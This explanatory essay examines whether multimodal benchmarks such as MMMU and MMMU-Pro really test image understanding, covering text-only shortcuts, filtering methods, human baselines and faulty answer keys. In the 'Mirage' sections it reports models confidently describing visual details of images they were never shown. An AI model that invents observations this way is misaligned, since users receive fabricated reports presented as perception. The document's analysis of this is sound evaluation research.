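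METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmarks and method of analysis. Doubling the pace is a large effect, but far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code would suggest.

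METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also judged the pace of research largely by how quickly Anthropic's models improved on benchmark tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to less well-defined work.

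## Whether MMMU questions need the picture

MMMU is meant to test understanding of text and pictures together, so a model shouldn't do well on it without the pictures. A text-only run checks this by giving the model every question with its pictures removed. Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, the most common kind in MMMU.

Models do much better than that. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the 847 multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without the pictures. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) later found that five smaller models from 2025 and 2026 averaged 51.2%.

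Some correct answers given without the picture are lucky guesses, and a model that can answer a question without its picture may still use the picture when it has one. So these answers don't show that half of any MMMU score is undeserved.

### How a model answers without looking

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2025) gives two examples of MMMU questions that Llama-3-70B, a model that can't accept images, answered correctly. One asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support. The question says that the standing figure in a cartoon represents the Grange, so anyone who knows that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation can choose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon.

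The other question shows a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) and asks for the labels of the five stages of infection. The answer can be guessed without the figure, even though the labels could be in any order. Each option lists all five stages, and only one puts them in the order they happen, from attachment to lysis, when the cell bursts. Llama replied that it couldn't see the image and then picked that option.

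Both answers depend on background knowledge that a biology student would also have. MMMU is partly a test of such knowledge, but a right answer that relies on it is evidence about the model's knowledge of biology rather than its vision. The question may also have been in the model's training data, and a text-only run can't distinguish recall of the question from ordinary knowledge.

### The three steps of MMMU-Pro

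The MMMU team built MMMU-Pro to make these shortcuts harder. First, they had four open language models try each MMMU question ten times without the picture, requiring an answer even when a model said it needed the picture. They dropped a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times. Independent random guessing among four options would remove fewer than one question in 10,000, so the filter rarely drops a question by luck. It is lenient, though, because a question could stay in even if two of the models always got it right. The team then drew 60 of the remaining questions from each of the 30 subjects.

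MMMU-Pro then increased the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people checked the result in two rounds. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their pictures, which left 1,730. With ten options on most questions, random guessing scores 12.8% instead of 24.9%.

Finally, annotators put each question inside the image by displaying it on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and taking a screenshot or photo. In this version, the model receives only the image and has to read the question from it.

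GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two, and by that measure models scored between 16.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 26.9 points (VILA-1.5-40B) lower than on MMMU.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues conclude that MMMU-Pro reduces shortcuts and guessing. Removing questions answerable from text alone lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points, while adding answer options lowered it by 10.7. Part of the larger drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answers to 53% of the filtered questions and guessed at random on the others. It would score 64.7% with four options and 59.0% with ten, which accounts for about half of the drop. The new wrong answers may also have been harder to rule out.

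The screenshots still allow textual shortcuts. A model that reads "the Grange" in a photo of a screen can answer from memory and ignore the cartoon. This version adds the difficulty of handling words and pictures in a single image. VILA's score fell at this step from 35.9% to 14.1%, close to random choice, which is why its overall drop was the largest. GPT-4o could transcribe the words with 92.3% accuracy but still scored lower on the screenshots, so reading them wasn't its main problem.

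These drops are for 2024 models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. The gap between the two tests has also narrowed. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on MMMU and, with tools, 84.6% on MMMU-Pro. A stronger model guesses on fewer questions, so extra answer options should lower its score less.

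### The "Mirage" experiments

In March 2026 a Stanford team reported in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) that much newer models also did well without pictures, even on MMMU-Pro. They call a model's confident description of a picture it was not given a "mirage". They wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them with no picture attached. On average, the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model used a picture.

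The team then tested four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the 2.5 and 3 versions of Gemini Pro) on six benchmarks, with and without the visual material. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological, two used video, and the sixth was MMMU-Pro. For each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a mirage-score:

mirage-score = (accuracy without pictures ÷ accuracy with pictures) × 100%

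Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. In every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was greater than the accuracy the pictures added.

The wording of the prompt affected accuracy. In the main experiment, the researchers told the model to answer from the provided image and didn't mention that there wasn't one. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and the same in 2. Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, when the prompt named MicroVQA as the source of the questions.

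Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when it is told to guess, but makes up a picture that fits a likely answer when it answers as if there were one. Making up a picture may lead it to use patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise wouldn't. They think the dataset's name helps because models have learned the benchmark's structure, and perhaps some of its questions, from public data. If this explanation is right, a filter that tells models to guess will miss some questions that models can answer without a picture.

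These explanations are inferences from scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal mechanism. More ordinary explanations are also possible. A model may hedge or give up sooner when it is clear that the picture is missing, and a dataset name may signal an exam where declining to answer earns nothing. The main MMMU-Pro prompt also named the dataset and required an answer, so the mirage scores include any benefit from doing so.

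### Correcting the ratio for chance

The mirage-score counts lucky guesses as accuracy the model keeps without the pictures. The version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD that the Stanford team used has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% with the pictures and guessed at random without them would have a mirage-score of 62.5%, even though it got no help from the text.

A fairer ratio subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, c, from both scores:

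(accuracy without pictures − c) ÷ (accuracy with pictures − c)

For MMMU-Pro, c depends on the number of answer options. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but its official score is based on questions with up to ten options, so the table shows the correction for both.

| Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Mirage-score | Corrected, four options | Corrected, ten options |
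|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% | 47% |

The corrected ratios are lower but still large. With the text alone, the models achieved between a third and two-thirds of their accuracy above chance, depending on the model and the number of options. The claim that the text contributes more than the pictures no longer holds for Gemini 3 Pro, and it holds for GPT-5.1 only if the questions had ten options.

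Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both saw the pictures, but 5 points lower when neither did. Better guessing from the text therefore can't explain its improvement.

Scores on the original MMMU suggest the same thing over a longer period. Text-only accuracy was about 52% for GPT-4o and 51% for Yuan and colleagues' five newer models, while the best scores with pictures rose from 69% to nearly 89%. The comparison is rough because those five were not the leading models, which may do better without pictures. But *HumanVQA* (2026) reports a large gap on a different picture test too, with GPT-6-Luna scoring 88.4% with the pictures and 54.3% without them.

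### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a way to clean up an existing benchmark. Every model in the comparison first takes the test without pictures. The evaluator removes each question that any model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored. The evaluator can also train a text-only model to find more questions to remove, but the researchers didn't do this here.

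They applied the filter to MMMU-Pro with three models. Without pictures, GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 and Gemini 3 Pro 772. They then removed every question that any of the models had got right, which left 428, or about a quarter. With pictures, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% on the full set to 67.1% on the remaining questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 81.0% to 72.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed, from 68.0% to 68.2%.

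Much of this removal could happen by luck, for the same reason that extra attempts raise a coding agent's score. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, so B-Clean would remove more than half of a four-option test even if the models knew nothing. With ten options, the chance is 27%. If ten models guessed on the four-option test, B-Clean would remove 94% of it. The cleaned benchmark therefore shrinks as more models are compared, whatever the quality of the questions.

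The filter removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, more than guessing would explain with either number of options. Many of the questions must be answerable from the text, but the number removed doesn't show how many. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) criticises the same rule. On a different set of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models was right without the picture 46.1% of the time. Leaving out one model lowered that figure to as little as 38.3%. The paper concludes that for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, such counts "say little".

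The filter used to clean the set removes easy questions along with those answerable from the text alone, because a model that knows a subject well is more likely to be right with or without the picture. GPT-5.1's drop of 8.9 points on the cleaned set therefore doesn't measure how much its original score was inflated. Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

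Even for that purpose, small differences mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, but its 1.1-point lead amounts to only about five questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged score is also odd. With pictures, it scored 68.0% on the full test, or about 1,176 right answers. About 292 of those were on the 428 questions that survived the filter, so about 884 were on the 1,302 that were removed. Without pictures, it had already answered 858 of those 1,302 correctly. If it had kept all 858 correct answers when it could see the pictures, it would have solved only about 26 of the other 444, or 6%. That seems unlikely for a model that solved 68% of the questions no model could answer from the text. More likely, it changed many correct answers once it saw the pictures, or the two runs differed in some other way, such as the number of options.

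The cleaned MMMU-Pro provides good evidence that models use pictures. All three models scored between 67% and 73% on questions that none of them had answered correctly from the text alone, far above what guessing would give. On the cleaned MicroVQA, a biomedical test, the models scored 15% to 23%, close to the 20% or so that guessing among its five options would give. The case against relying on benchmark scores is therefore much stronger for MicroVQA than for MMMU-Pro.

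Testing each question many times makes a filter less sensitive to lucky guesses. To build MMGist, a selection of questions from 18 existing benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues had five models answer each question eight times without the picture. They removed a multiple-choice question if more than half of the 40 answers were right, which would almost never happen by random guessing. MMGist kept 15.7% of MMMU's questions, but this figure doesn't show how many need their pictures, because two further filters removed questions that nearly every model solved with the picture and questions with faults such as a wrong answer key.

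Across all 18 benchmarks, the filters lowered scores substantially but barely changed the ranking of 27 models, with a correlation of 0.98. Questions that don't need their pictures can therefore inflate scores without much effect on which models rank higher. But the 27 models ranged from very small to leading ones, so the correlation could be high even if closely matched models switched places.

### Answerable without the picture, or answered without it

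A text-only run shows whether a model can answer a question without the picture, but not whether it ignores the picture when it has one. A biologist could guess the order of the bacteriophage stages from the options but would normally check the figure as well. A model may do the same, and its answer would be identical whether or not it checked.

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, gave models either the right question with a picture from a different question, or the right picture and answer options with an unrelated question. They consider this better than leaving the picture out, because a missing or blank picture is unlike a model's normal input and can cause unpredictable behaviour. On MMMU, a majority vote of three open models scored about 45% with the correct inputs, 38% with the wrong picture and 27% when both the picture and the question were wrong.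 The text alone was therefore enough for 11 of the 18 points above the 27% baseline.

Models can also sometimes answer from the picture and the options without the question. In one example, the picture showed two creatures and the options were "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". A model chose "symbiotic" even when the question was replaced with one asking where a giraffe was. On MMMU-Pro, which reduced the help that models get from the text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 34% normally, 19% with only the right question, 20% with only the right picture, and 11% with neither. These models are much weaker than the current leaders, so the scores may be different now.

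In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in models' internal activity that an answer given with a picture didn't depend on it. The answer alone can't reveal this, so they labelled answers indirectly, by comparing them with the model's responses without the picture. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer a mirage. If it said without the picture that it couldn't tell, they labelled its answer with the picture genuine. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the picture was present.

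On MMMU-Pro, a probe that used the difference between matched pairs of answers was right 91% of the time for one open model and 79% for another. A probe that used one answer at a time was right 65% and 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that in some mirages the model answers straight from the text, and in others it forms an internal picture of something that isn't there. The labels also only partly solve the original problem, because a model that examined the picture carefully and confirmed its first guess would give the same answer in both runs and could count as a mirage.

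A more direct test would change the picture so that the right answer changes. If someone swapped two labels in the bacteriophage figure and added the new correct answer to the options, a model that relied on the usual order instead of the figure would still give the old answer. VQAv2, an older dataset, used this principle by pairing each question with two pictures that gave it different answers.

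Better questions can also make shortcuts useless. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the picture, but only 5% to 9% without it. Background knowledge and luck can therefore explain few of the correct answers.

### Training on the test to find its patterns

An ordinary text-only run shows what a model can already answer without pictures. Brown and colleagues' stress test measures how much more a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test itself. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a language model on the questions and correct answers from four of them, without pictures, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so the model never trains on the questions it is answering.

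This works well at exposing tests built from templates. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark about space and distance in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, when a question asks whether a pile of books or another object is closer, the answer is the books in 60 of 64 cases. A model can learn these patterns from the answers and score well without seeing the images or videos.

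When Brown and colleagues first published the method in November 2025, they reported that training on the text raised accuracy by 33.3 points on CV-Bench, 31.4 on VSI-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. Their revised paper uses a different base model and reports smaller gains of 13.1 points on CV-Bench and 17.9 on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, the average probability that the model gave to the right option fell by 0.7 points, but the share of questions where it ranked the right option highest rose by 5.4 points.

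By either measure, MMMU has few patterns that this method can learn, so GPT-4o's text-only score of 52.3% must come mostly from what it already knew. A test on one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, supports this. Removing the 100 most suspect questions from the 900-question validation set widened the gap between the model's scores with and without pictures from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so choosing the suspect ones had no clear effect.

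This counts in MMMU's favour, since a company couldn't raise its score much just by learning which answers tend to be correct. But it also makes the remaining problem harder to fix, because a designer can balance the answers in a template more easily than they can stop a model from knowing what the Grange was. Brown and colleagues got this null result with a 7-billion-parameter model, though, and a stronger one might find patterns it missed.

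### An audit that subtracts chance

MMStar is a set of 1,500 four-option questions. Its designers tried to make every question depend on its picture, partly by removing questions that language models could answer without it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this had worked by running three small models on MMStar with and without the pictures. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was identical both times.

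The models did equally well with and without the picture on about a fifth of MMStar questions, but some of these ties happen by chance and don't show that the picture is unnecessary. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the text-only results among the questions 999 times, moving all three models' results together. This kept each model's overall accuracy the same but broke the link between a question's two results. On average, 17.0% of the shuffled questions were still ties. The observed share was 3.2 points above that average and higher than in any of the 999 shuffles, so the effect is real but small.

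Even among the 303 questions, most weren't answerable from the text. All three models were wrong both with and without the picture on 164 of them, so these were too hard for the models or had a wrong answer key. All three were right both times on only 26. If every model had guessed at random in the text-only run, all three would have been right on about 23 of the 1,500 questions. But one model, GPT-5-nano, gave no readable option for two-thirds of the questions when the pictures were missing, so guessing probably explains only some of the 26.

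The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where background knowledge is most likely to make the picture unnecessary. Coarse perception, which tests the general content of a picture, showed no excess. MMMU's college-level questions depend much more on subject knowledge, and its designers didn't screen them with language models. The same audit would therefore probably find a larger excess in MMMU.

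The audit also shows that a raw count depends heavily on the evaluator's choice of models. Leaving out one of the three models raised the share of ties to between 25.5% and 34.4%, depending on which one was left out. The excess over chance varied less, from 3.2 to 7.7 points.

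## Whether exam questions with pictures test expert work

Answering an MMMU question correctly may show only that a model is good at exams, even if the model makes full use of the picture. Most of the questions were originally written to check whether students had learned a course. Models may seem capable of expert work because several now score higher than the people MMMU calls "human experts", whose scores range from 76.2% to 88.6%.

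### Who set the human range

This range comes from 90 students, three per subject, who each answered only the 30 validation questions in their own subject. A student's score could therefore only change in steps of 3.3 points, so nobody could have scored exactly 76.2% or 88.6%. But the three figures Yue and colleagues give match totals of 686, 743 and 797 right answers out of 900. Each "expert" is apparently a composite of 30 students, one per subject, and the best one probably combines the top scorer in every subject.

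If so, luck could account for most of the range. Suppose three equally able students each have an 83% chance of answering any question correctly. On 30 questions, the best of the three would score about 6 points above the middle one on average, and the worst about 6 points below. The actual gaps were 6.0 and 6.4 points. The top figure of 88.6% may therefore reflect luck more than an outstanding expert's ability. The average for all 90 students was about 82.4%.

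MMMU-Pro's human scores are estimates. Yue, Zheng and colleagues reused the students' answers to the original questions, reasoning that the students had to write out their working and so had probably guessed very little. Where an answer had no detailed working, they substituted a random choice from the new options. The estimates range from 73.0% to 85.4% with ten options and from 75.4% to 88.6% with four. They assumed people would do equally well on the screenshot version, and they acknowledge the estimates may be biased.

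Vals AI used the four-option version, and by September 2026 six of the 93 models in its ranking had scored above the best composite student's 88.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.64%, but its 2-point lead could be due to chance. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about 1 point, and the human figure, based on 900 answers, is about as uncertain. The comparison with an average student is much clearer, since 37 models beat the middle human estimate of 82.1%.

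Leading models answer MMMU questions at least as well as final-year students with a textbook, and they do so in all 30 subjects, which few people could. Vals AI calls the questions graduate-level, but the human scores come from students who hadn't yet graduated. A radiologist with ten years of practice might score higher than these students, or lower on basic science that the students had revised more recently. MMMU has no scores from practising professionals to show which is true.

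### What multiple choice adds to a score

Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, with the right answer always among the options. A student or a model can work backwards from the options, eliminate the implausible ones, or do a rough calculation and pick the nearest number. Yue, Zheng and colleagues looked at questions that models got right with four options but wrong with ten, and found that models often chose the closest option without reaching a definite answer.

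Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, measured how much multiple-choice options raise scores. While building DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of existing picture tests, they removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. They then used a language model to check whether each free answer meant the same as the official one. Across 27 small models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. The model that scored highest with the options lost nearly 35 points.

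Guessing explains less than half of the fall. A model that could answer 40.5% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 55%, leaving about 22 points unexplained. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, and a working expert wouldn't get that help. But options also show what kind of answer is expected, such as a name or a process, so some questions become unclear without them. The judge may also have rejected some good answers.

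Some questions make no sense without options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". For these, Joshi and colleagues rotate the options through every position and give credit only if the model picks the right answer every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time would pass one question in 256 on average, and a model that always picks the first option would never pass.

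These results probably exaggerate the problem for the best current models. Joshi and colleagues report that the two formats agreed more closely for models scoring above 80% on the multiple-choice version. Pure guessing also adds little to high scores. If Claude Fable 5.1 guessed whenever it didn't know, it would need to know 87.5% of the answers to score 90.6% with four options, so guessing would have added only about 3 points. How much it gains from recognising or eliminating answers is unknown, but an open-ended run of MMMU-Pro would test this directly.

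### Whether a right answer comes with the supporting facts

A person who solves a problem about a diagram can usually also say what the diagram shows and which principle applies. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do the same. For each question it takes from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, it adds one question about what is in the picture and another about the knowledge needed. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly.

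In one MathVista question, the lines bisecting angles B and C of a triangle meet at a point O. Angle A is 110°, and the task is to find angle BOC. GPT-4o applied the right rule, 90° + A/2, and got 145°. But it counted five triangles in the figure when there were two, and on a question testing whether it knew the general rule, it chose a formula that contradicted the one it had used.

The table gives the results for the MMMU questions.

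| | GPT-4o | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Original question right | 54.9% | 49.2% |
| All three questions right | 25.1% | 38.1% |
| Picture question right | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Picture question right, if the original was right | 63.3% | 93.6% |
| Knowledge question right | 55.2% | 69.4% |
| Knowledge question right, if the original was right | 56.5% | 80.7% |

GPT-4o beat the students on the original questions but fell well behind them when all three answers counted. Anyone's score drops when there are three chances to make a mistake, but the students lost 11 points and GPT-4o lost 30. The lower rows are more informative because they show that students who had solved the original question were much more likely to get the supporting questions right. For GPT-4o, solving the original question made almost no difference, so a right answer was hardly any evidence that it had read the picture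 correctly.

Not every supporting question is a prerequisite. Finding angle BOC doesn't require counting the triangles, so GPT-4o's miscount doesn't show that its answer of 145° was a lucky guess. Huang and colleagues also asked models to answer directly, which puts the models at a disadvantage on questions that need several steps. The models they tested date from 2024. GPT-4o scores between 62% and 64% in Vals AI's MMMU-Pro ranking, more than 25 points below the leaders, so we can't assume the leaders are as inconsistent.

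The students' 49.2% is also a reason to be cautious about human baselines, because it is 27 points below the lowest figure in MMMU's own human range. GPT-4o scored above the students but far below MMMU's human baseline. The two human groups answered different selections of questions, and probably differed in how well their training matched the subject and in what they could look up.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

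Yue and colleagues analysed 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed three to mistakes in MMMU itself. Since GPT-4V missed about 44% of the questions, this suggests that roughly 1% of the whole test is faulty. The estimate rests on only three cases, and it leaves out any question where GPT-4V's answer matched an incorrect answer key. Checking the remaining questions would be slow, because only 17.6% of MMMU's questions come with a written explanation of the answer.

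*JMMMU-Pro* (2025) reports two corrections to JMMMU, a Japanese benchmark partly translated from MMMU. One was to an agriculture question whose label suggests it came from MMMU.

Joshi and colleagues found a far higher figure for MMMU-Pro. They took the 855 questions that all 27 of their small models had failed and had GPT-5.2 compare each one with its official answer. It rejected 420 of them, or 24.3% of the test. It judged that 331 were ambiguous, 256 had a wrong official answer, and 74 had an image whose resolution was too low, with some questions having more than one problem. The instructions told GPT-5.2 to reject a question when in doubt. That is reasonable when a team can spare some good questions, but it makes 24.3% a poor estimate of the error rate.

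The figure of 420 rejected questions must be too high if it means questions that nobody could get right. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, missed only 162 of the 1,730 questions in Vals AI's run. Even if all of those were among the 420, it matched the official answer on the other 258. By the same reasoning, it matched at least 94 of the 256 official answers that GPT-5.2 considered wrong. It may have guessed some of these or picked the most likely reading of an ambiguous question. It may also have seen the answer key in training, in which case it earned points that a well-informed human would lose.

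Faulty questions matter more as scores rise, because they make up a growing share of what a good model still gets wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this on ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen partly because an image classifier failed on them. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on pictures flagged as mislabelled. If MMMU-Pro is similar, much of the gap between 91% and 100% may reflect mistakes in the test, and a model that closed the gap might only have learned to reproduce those mistakes.

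### From the exam item to the job

A radiologist examining a series of images from a patient with a persistent cough doesn't know where the abnormality is, or whether there is one. They compare the images with earlier scans and the patient's history, and may recommend another test if the images are inconclusive. An engineer investigating a cracked bracket has to decide what to measure before there is any diagram to read.

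The writer of an MMMU question has already done much of the expert's work by choosing a relevant picture. Only 854 of the 11,550 questions, or 7.4%, use more than one image, so the test rarely requires anyone to combine visual sources. Every question has an answer, so a model never gains by noticing that information is missing. About 3% of the GPT-4V errors that Yue and colleagues examined were refusals to answer. An exam always counts a refusal as a failure, even though "I can't tell from this image" is sometimes the correct report in a clinic.

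The questions test some of what experts know about pictures. In one computer-science diagram, GPT-4V identified the double circles but failed to interpret them as marking an "accept state", a point at which the machine in the diagram accepts its input. A reader who doesn't know this convention can't understand the diagram, even if they see it clearly.

An overall score can also hide weakness in one subject. MMMU-Pro has at most 60 questions in each subject, about 3.5% of the total. A model could fail every question in one subject and still score over 90% overall by getting 94% of the rest right. A hospital or an engineering firm would need the score for its own field, and 60 questions are too few to estimate it very precisely.

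### Perception and medical questions in 2026

Exam scores would be more misleading if the same models did badly on simpler visual tasks or on medical images. MMGist, by Yuan and colleagues, reports separate scores for seven abilities, all after the same filtering. The table shows four of these scores for three models, next to Vals AI's scores for them on the full MMMU-Pro. The "exam questions" are those from MMMU and MMMU-Pro that remained after filtering.

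| Model | Full MMMU-Pro | Exam questions | Perception | Medical | Visual logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 70.2% | 75.4% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 60.9% | 58.5% | 46.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 54.9% | 51.2% | 37.5% | 22.4% |

The first column isn't comparable with the last three, because MMGist removed the questions that nearly every model could answer. Among the filtered scores, all three models do about as well on perception as on the exam questions, so these results don't support the idea that models pass exams but fail at basic perception. The models score 12 to 17 points lower on the medical questions, which come from two benchmarks, SLAKE and MedXpertQA. A model that did well on MMMU's medical subjects could still do poorly on these.

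Models score by far the lowest on visual logic, which covers tasks such as working out which image comes next in a sequence. Filtering doesn't explain this, because 27 models averaged only 31.1% on the logic questions before filtering, compared with 72.9% on the exam questions. Some of the difference is deliberate, since the logic questions include ZeroBench, which was meant to be impossible for the models of the time.

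The newest model in the table dates from early 2026, and MMGist's published results don't include Claude Fable 5.1 or the other models that later led on MMMU-Pro. The results show that a few months before those models took the lead, a high exam score didn't guarantee good visual logic or medical performance. Finding out whether that is still true would require a new test, because the top MMMU-Pro scores are already too close to the maximum to show it.

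Yuan and colleagues also ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high, the average score on exam questions rose from 53.9% to 60.1%, while the average for perception rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%. Medical scores peaked at medium effort and were about a point higher at high effort than at low. Longer reasoning evidently improves how models use visual information more than how well they perceive it, so a company that raises its MMMU score this way shouldn't expect the same gain in reading scans.

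Among the small models in DatBench, versions trained to think at length did 37% better in mathematics than their ordinary counterparts, in relative terms, but 54% worse at reading text in photographs. The average score of Yuan and colleagues' larger models on diagrams and text recognition rose slightly with more reasoning effort, from 64.3% to 66.2%, so the weakness seems to come from the small size of the models rather than the question format.

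### The case for exam questions

Exam questions are cheap to run and cover many subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 used about 4,800 tokens per MMMU-Pro question. At Vals AI's listed price of $50 per million output tokens, each question cost at most 24 cents, or about $415 for the whole test. The test covers 30 subjects, and no specialist has to mark the answers. Specialists would have to write realistic tasks for each of those fields and probably judge the results, so there would be far fewer tasks.

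Yue and colleagues claimed only that a high score is necessary, so the gap between exams and jobs doesn't contradict them. A company can still use a low score to rule out a model without paying for a more realistic trial. The gap is a problem for readers who assume that a model that reaches the "human expert" line can do the job.

MMGist is a more informative version of the same kind of test. Its filters kept 7,262 of 23,250 questions, and human reviewers confirmed that 1,569 of the removed questions were faulty. The best model averaged 66.8% across the seven abilities, which leaves room for newer models to show progress. Scoring each ability separately also reveals weaknesses that an overall score would hide.

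The average score fell by 20.3 points after filtering, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the easier questions had inflated scores. Only part of that fall can be inflation, because MMGist, like the B-Clean filter, also drops questions that are merely easy. In the original collection, models averaged above 90% accuracy on 49.7% of the questions. DatBench goes further by favouring questions that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong. On its general benchmarks, this widened the range of scores from 65–80% to 10–65%. The wider range makes models easier to rank, but a score of 65% on such a selection is an even poorer measure of how often a model would be right in ordinary use.

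MMGist still consists of closed questions, each with a picture and an answer in the key. Yuan and colleagues warn against taking its scores as a sign that a model is ready for real-world use.

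## Whether benchmark scores predict results on other tasks

The most direct way to tell whether a higher SWE-bench score reflects broad ability is to compare the model's results across different tests. A model with broader ability should also do better on tests built in other ways, and on work that nobody has graded yet, but if it has only become better at small Python repairs, its other scores might not change much.

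Agreement between systems within one benchmark can't show whether scores predict results on other tasks. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one had solved. If each system's successes had been scattered at random, the figure would have been 77.4%. The systems also tend to fail on tasks that people expected to be slow. Developers had rated 49% of the tasks that all the top ten systems solved as taking under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of those that none of them solved. So the systems mostly find the same tasks hard and differ in how hard a task they can solve, but that would be true whether the benchmark measured software engineering or just Python bug fixing.

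### How a common factor is computed

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same analysis to AI models. He starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescales each column to the same average and spread so that a hard test counts as much as an easy one. He then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component, and the weights are the tests' loadings.

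Take three tests, in coding, picture questions and mathematics, and suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.7:

| | Coding | Pictures | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pictures | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Maths | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The strength of the first component is the largest eigenvalue of this table, which here equals the sum of a row, 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so the first component explains 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. If the three tests were unrelated, it would still explain 33%, so that is the baseline for judging the 80%.

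In this example, all three loadings are 0.58. A model that is one standard deviation above average on every test scores 0.58 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.7 on the component. A model that is two standard deviations above average in coding, one above in pictures and exactly average in maths also scores 1.7. Readers can't tell the two models apart from the component score, although the difference would matter a great deal to a software company.

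### How much one factor explains

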